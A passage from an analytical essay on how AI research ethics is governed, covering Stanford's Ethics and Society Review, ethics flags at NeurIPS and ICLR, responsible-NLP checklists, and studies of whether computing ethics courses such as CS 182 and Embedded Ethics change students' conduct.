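First-year applicants had complained that the prompt was vague, and the team had learned that researchers without ethical training need more guidance. The later template therefore listed common risks, with an example of how to reduce each. After reading the examples, one group building an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised that somebody could use it to design poisons.

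The researchers offered to publicise the intended uses of their work and monitor how people used it, and the panel pressed them to do more. They consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the ESR of their own accord. The ESR then began developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is the strongest example in favour of the process, because the researchers did more than the grant required.

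However, the response includes no new count of how many projects changed, so the first-year survey remains the main measure of the ESR's effect. Stanford HAI still uses the review. Its *2026 Seed Grants* call, for about 25 awards of up to $75,000 with an August deadline, required a one-page ESR statement and listed the ESR's recommendations among the selection criteria.

### Review after the work is done

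Most AI scientists never apply to HAI and are more likely to encounter ethics review when they submit a finished paper to a conference. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, the ordinary reviewers can flag a paper for ethics reviewers to examine. In 2023 they flagged 502 papers, or 3.77% of submissions, according to NeurIPS (2023). The ethics reviewers advise and suggest ways to reduce harm, but only the main programme committee decides whether to accept a paper. NeurIPS (2026) told prospective ethics reviewers that the process is not punitive and that the committee rejects papers only in rare cases of gross violation.

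*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such flags change research. The team studied ICLR, another leading conference, because it publishes reviews even of rejected papers. Between 2022 and 2026 reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team found later public versions of 446 of these and compared each with the original. In 217 the authors had made no visible change that addressed the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. In only 76 (17%) had they changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing names from a dataset or obtaining IRB approval.

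Some flags were probably mistaken, and Nishi and colleagues could not trace projects that authors had abandoned because of a flag. Their 17% also can't be compared directly with the ESR's 58%, because they looked for changes in the papers themselves, whereas the ESR asked researchers whether they felt its influence. By Nishi and colleagues' stricter test, the stress-sensing team's promise to write about privacy would probably count as a change of wording.

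Timing explains part of the result, because researchers have usually collected their data by the time a reviewer objects to how they did it. Even the ESR came too late for one interviewee, who had already gathered the data that worried the panel. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics submission before the full paper, which would bring conferences closer to the ESR's model.

Reviewers' leverage over researchers also matters. In the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read in full, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper had been rejected. Only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview, so the motives are less certain than the pattern. The ESR could have the same weakness, since it has less leverage once HAI pays out the grant. Bernstein and colleagues planned to follow up through annual grant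 reports. But in its 2026 call, HAI asks for a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, and does not mention the commitments in the ESR statement. Comparing those commitments with the papers that followed would test the ESR better than another survey.

Asking researchers to fill in a form achieves even less. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists that accompanied papers at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing. They found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, and that 44.9% of the explanations for answering "no" to a question were poor, often because they were very short or empty. A funder's leverage does not fix this by itself. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a funding round in which applicants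 had to address risks and ethical concerns. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Early ESR applicants made a similar mistake and wrote about risks to their research participants, but a panel was there to direct them back to the effects on society.

### Delay and paperwork

Bernstein expected researchers to complain that he was adding red tape. He told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences he was surprised that all the survey's respondents were willing to go through the ESR again and that over half thought it had improved their design. Levi responded to the concern about red tape by calling the ESR "more of a collaborative than a compliance model".

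One engineer who went through several rounds disagreed, saying the last reply felt like "busy work" because the panel's questions were never going to change the research and the panel just wanted an answer on file. Still, most applicants had to write only a page, and none of the interviewees wanted it shortened.

The burden falls more heavily on the reviewers. A faculty panel can read 40 proposals, but Magnus doubted that the same arrangement would work for 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that staff or junior researchers could screen out the low-risk half. That would save time, but the panel found new risks in 18 of the 25 seed proposals it cleared without further exchange, so a quick screening might miss some risks that the full panel would catch.

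### What a company could withhold

Companies pay for their own research, so no outside funder can withhold a grant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest a company could tie review to something else its researchers want, such as permission to hire an intern or a full-time employee. Access to computing power would probably work better for teams that train large models. The broad ethics review that Microsoft Research has run since 2013 helped inspire the ESR.

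A company's review could be stronger than Stanford's in one respect, because an employee who needs the company's computers mostly can't take a rejected project elsewhere. Researchers whom the ESR turns down can seek other funding, which is how Bernstein and colleagues respond to concerns about academic freedom. But HAI loses little if a $75,000 project starts a month late, whereas a company racing its competitors may lose a great deal, and the managers who would have to enforce the delay are held responsible for the loss.

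Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company's review had changed anything. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many corporate ethics committees keep their procedures and decisions secret and bind outside experts with strict non-disclosure agreements. It reports that company reviewers had approved a Google research paper that contributed to the surveillance of China's Uighur population.

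## Whether teaching ethics to computer scientists changes what they do

Few engineers at companies will face a panel like Stanford's, but many learn to program at a university, and Reich wants them to learn ethics there too. In Stanford HAI's *Building an Ethical Computational Mindset* (2020), he hoped to make ethical questions "inescapable" for every computer science major. He said a professional ethics would come "by educating the next generation", which he expected to take time.

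The word "inescapable" makes sense given Stanford's history. The university had offered a course on computer ethics for some thirty years, yet in 2018 a student could still finish the computer science major without encountering the subject, as Lesiv (2018) reported in *CS + Ethics*. When the lecturer asked his class of 150 that winter how many of them expected to write software that would affect people's safety, two raised their hands.

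Requiring students to study ethics can make it harder to teach, though. Eric Roberts took over the course in the 1990s, after ethics had become a requirement of the major, and called his first year of teaching it a "negative" experience. His predecessors had taught students who chose to be there, but many of his seemed to regard the class as "time taken away from their start-up". Reich has helped lead two attempts to reach such students, one through a separate course and the other through lessons within other courses.

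### A separate course

Reich, Sahami and Weinstein first taught CS 182, a course on ethics, public policy and technological change, in 2019. Reich had told Lesiv that nobody engages students by making them compare Kant with Mill, so the course relies on code and on case studies, which the teachers hired journalists to research. In a 2020 paper about the course, the three teachers and Hilary Cohen call their approach "deeply multidisciplinary". Every student completes technical assignments, a policy memo and a philosophy paper.

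In the unit on criminal justice, students work with an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and weigh how far its predictions can be both accurate and fair. One year's policy assignment, according to Stanford Engineering's *How the Computer Science Department is teaching ethics to its students*, was a memo on whether the university should switch to driverless vehicles.

By winter 2026 Reich and Sahami were teaching the course without Weinstein and had added a unit on frontier AI. In their syllabus, *CS182* (2026), the two technical assignments together count for 20% of the standard grade, the same as the philosophy paper. The original teachers had planned for hundreds of students. A version that satisfies Stanford's writing requirement takes at most 100.

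In Jordan's interview *Charting an Ethical Course for Technology's Future*, Reich said that computer science students were generally scared of the philosophy paper, but Sahami added that most of the class named it as the assignment that had taught them the most. In The Stanford Review's *CS182*, a student who took the course in 2019 complained of a progressive slant, five-minute primers on famous philosophers, and an assignment about reoffending that was so loose that one classmate made his model "fair" by removing defendants' previous convictions from the data.

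The story about the classmate is less damaging to the course than it sounds. He had found a real trade-off of the kind the unit is about, since a model that doesn't use previous convictions may treat groups more equally but predict less accurately. Whether he learned anything depends on whether someone then made him defend his choice. The complaint about shallow philosophy is harder to dismiss because the course covers four large subjects in one quarter.

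Since 2025 Reich has also taught a course on AI governance with three colleagues. It combines philosophy with law, geopolitics and technical methods. The course suits his recent interest in regulation, but like CS 182 it reaches only the students who enrol.

### Ethics inside the core courses

Embedded Ethics, which Stanford began in fall 2020, teaches ethics within courses that computer science students already take. The idea came from Harvard, where the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons launched Embedded EthiCS in 2017 with four courses and one graduate fellow. By spring 2023 it had reached 9,500 students through 47 courses, according to Stanford HAI's *Teaching Responsible Computer Science* (2023).

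At Stanford, postdoctoral fellows work with the computer science faculty to write lectures, homework and assessments for each core course. Reich and Sahami are the faculty leads, and Anne Newman directs the programme, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Embedded Ethics*.

Stanford Engineering's *A new program at Stanford is embedding ethics into computer science* describes an assignment that Kathleen Creel, the first fellow, helped write for the algorithms course. Students design an algorithm that chooses where a large distributor should build warehouses, and so which customers get their parcels in one day and which in two. An obvious solution puts the warehouses where existing demand is high and drivers' routes are short. When students examine the result, they find that it denies one-day delivery to Black neighbourhoods that lenders had redlined, or marked as too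 risky for loans. They then write a second algorithm that keeps costs down but spreads the coverage evenly, and explain what equity and inclusion mean to them.

An algorithm can produce this result without using race, because past discrimination has shaped the demand and the routes. Low cost is a good goal, but pursuing it alone causes the harm, so the assignment challenges the optimization mindset that Reich and his co-authors criticise in *System Error*. Creel wanted students to see that choosing an algorithm is a moral choice as well as a technical one, and to make such thinking "a natural part of their practice".

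Doing this at work is harder than doing it in the exercise. The instructor sets up the exercise so that students notice the neighbourhoods, but an engineer has to think to check them. The engineer's manager also has to accept the second algorithm, which may well cost more than the first.

### Interest and confidence

Researchers have mostly measured whether students like the modules and feel more capable afterwards. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85% of students in Harvard's pilot agreed that the guest lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues it covered. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), a study at Northeastern University, where Creel now teaches, also reports positive results, but it opens by acknowledging that the popularity of such modules has outpaced the evidence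 for them.

The University of Toronto has done more than most to test its modules. In 2022 Diane Horton and colleagues found that students' interest in ethics, and their confidence in identifying and raising ethical issues, rose significantly after two modules in an early programming course. A year later they found that more modules were not necessarily better, according to the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*. Abdalla and colleagues report that in the second study students' scores fell between semesters and a new module brought them back to their earlier level. Occasional reminders therefore seem to maintain the effect, but it does not build up as students move through the degree.

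This matters because an engineer who lacks the confidence to raise a problem probably won't raise it. But students can leave a good lecture feeling more confident than their skills justify.

### Reasoning and decisions

Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States for *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. Those who had completed an ethics or professionalism course scored higher on some measures of ethical reflection and of their ability to act. They were also more inclined to believe that technology alone can solve society's problems, a view known as techno-solutionism.

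This finding is awkward for Reich because techno-solutionism is close to the mindset he wants to correct. The survey cannot show that the courses caused techno-solutionism, since people who took one may have differed from the start. It also covered separate courses rather than embedded modules. Still, teaching could plausibly have this effect. The warehouse assignment ends with a better algorithm, and a student could conclude that ethics usually requires a better algorithm. CS 182 guards against this by making students write about policy as well.

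Students may also fail to use what they have learned. Abdalla and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which students on a computing ethics course worked through hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to deliver possibly faulty software to meet a deadline. Few mentioned the ethical theories they had studied.

The best-controlled experiment, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), tested a written code of ethics rather than a course. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each imagined joining a company as lead developer and chose what to do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from questions programmers had posted online. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to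 the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 situations.

The result is weaker evidence against ethics teaching than it may appear. Skimming a code before a questionnaire is very different from spending a term arguing about cases, and the comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company. In some situations there was little room for improvement. In one, 32 of the 34 students who had not seen the code already refused to take their employer's source code home. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a modest effect. On a question about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one particular option, compared with 59% of those who did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a sample this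 small.

One situation in the study by McNamara and colleagues resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner when inspectors tested them. Nineteen of the students recognised the story, and none of them would build such software. Those who did not mention it were significantly more willing. This fits Reich's preference for cases over theory. However, the study did not control which students knew about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

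### Conduct at work

Evidence about what people do after the course is scarce and comes almost entirely from their own reports. Horton's team asked Toronto students who had done industrial or research placements whether the modules had helped them with ethical situations there. Their answers suggested that the modules can help, though the team said this needed further assessment. Padiyath and colleagues found that people who scored higher on their index were more likely to report ethical behaviour at work, but could not tell whether the attitudes had led to the behaviour or the other way round.

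Abdalla and colleagues studied an earlier decision, where to apply for a job. They surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from institutions that teach AI ethics in some form. When respondents ranked six factors by how much they mattered in a job, pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. About two thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

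If respondents had applied to a company involved in work they objected to, such as military contracts, the survey then described that work and asked whether this changed anything. Only 55% of these respondents said they were now less likely to apply.

These results show that students can be taught ethics, hold an ethical objection and apply anyway. They don't show that ethics teaching fails, because the sample included nobody from a university without it, and students with no ethics teaching might have cared even less. The sample was also small, and the respondents were looking for work in a job market so poor that one offered to take an internship "from Satan".

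*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), which argues for extending the embedded approach to theory courses, says the movement's "deepest claim" is that such teaching produces graduates who reason ethically about the systems they build. It reports no known test of the claim for theory courses. Stanford is well placed to test a version of the claim. Its modules were introduced in one course in fall 2020 and were due in four more over the next two quarters, so researchers could compare graduates who took the same courses shortly before and shortly after the change. The pandemic would complicate the comparison, but it would still be more informative than another survey at the end of a lecture.

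### What students and employers make of it

Harvard's programme had been running for six years when The Harvard Crimson published Lattman's *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* in 2023. Lattman attended the ethics lecture in a programming course of nearly 200 students, two days after a midterm, and counted around 50 in the room. One student she interviewed called most of the lectures he had attended "funny-bad" and the programme "almost just performative". Others had enjoyed theirs, and Simmons said the feedback had been extremely positive. A few students' opinions and the attendance at one lecture are weak evidence about the programme as a whole.

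Lattman's account of her own homework is more telling. She had to write 400 words on what a software engineer who foresees that a design would cause harm should do. She quickly wrote that she would not make that design choice, as any decent person would say. But she did not know whether to refuse, protest or resign if a manager at Facebook ordered her to build it anyway.

Reich's distinction between personal and professional ethics explains why the lecture left her stuck. She already knew from personal ethics that the harm was wrong, but she needed professional ethics to know what an engineer does next. A hospital doctor could take the question to a committee, but engineers have no such committee that a lecturer could teach students to use. This suggests that teaching depends on the institutions Reich wants at least as much as they depend on teaching.

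Critics who stress incentives go further and say that graduates will do what their employers reward, whatever they learned. Reich and Sahami acknowledge this view in the opening slides for *CS 182*, where they quote a student who told The New York Times, "Everyone cares about ethics in tech before they get a contract." Some of Abdalla's respondents said that salary and prestige outweighed their concerns, and others said that the company would hire somebody else. The Volkswagen case is worse for Reich because ignorance was not the problem. McNamara and colleagues note that software engineers objected to the devices, but only to management, and the company went ahead.

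Those on Reich's side reply that a profession cannot enforce a standard its members have no shared words for. Geneticists could condemn He Jiankui within days partly because they had already agreed on what counted as irresponsible. Colleagues will not back an engineer who refuses to build something for ethical reasons if they think she is only arguing about a deadline.

Computing has had an ethical vocabulary for decades, but it was never widely shared. The ACM adopted a code in 1972, and Stanford has taught computer ethics since the 1980s. Yet only 63 of the 168 people in McNamara's experiment knew beforehand that the ACM had a code. Compulsory teaching could plausibly spread that vocabulary, even if it changed nobody's character.

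Teaching ethics might also show students what their classmates think. In Abdalla's survey, 22% of respondents felt strong concern about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought that strong concern was the field's view. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since someone with an unusually strong opinion can be right that the typical one is milder. Still, respondents also thought the field was less concerned than they were about military work, the environment and mental health. People who believe they are alone in their concern have little reason to speak up, and a discussion in a required course is one of the few occasions when they might learn that others share it.

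People already in the industry seem to want such occasions too. Weinstein told Jordan that when Reich and his co-teachers tried out their classes on technology professionals, the response was overwhelming. The participants wanted to question their companies' decisions among peers, without fear of retribution.
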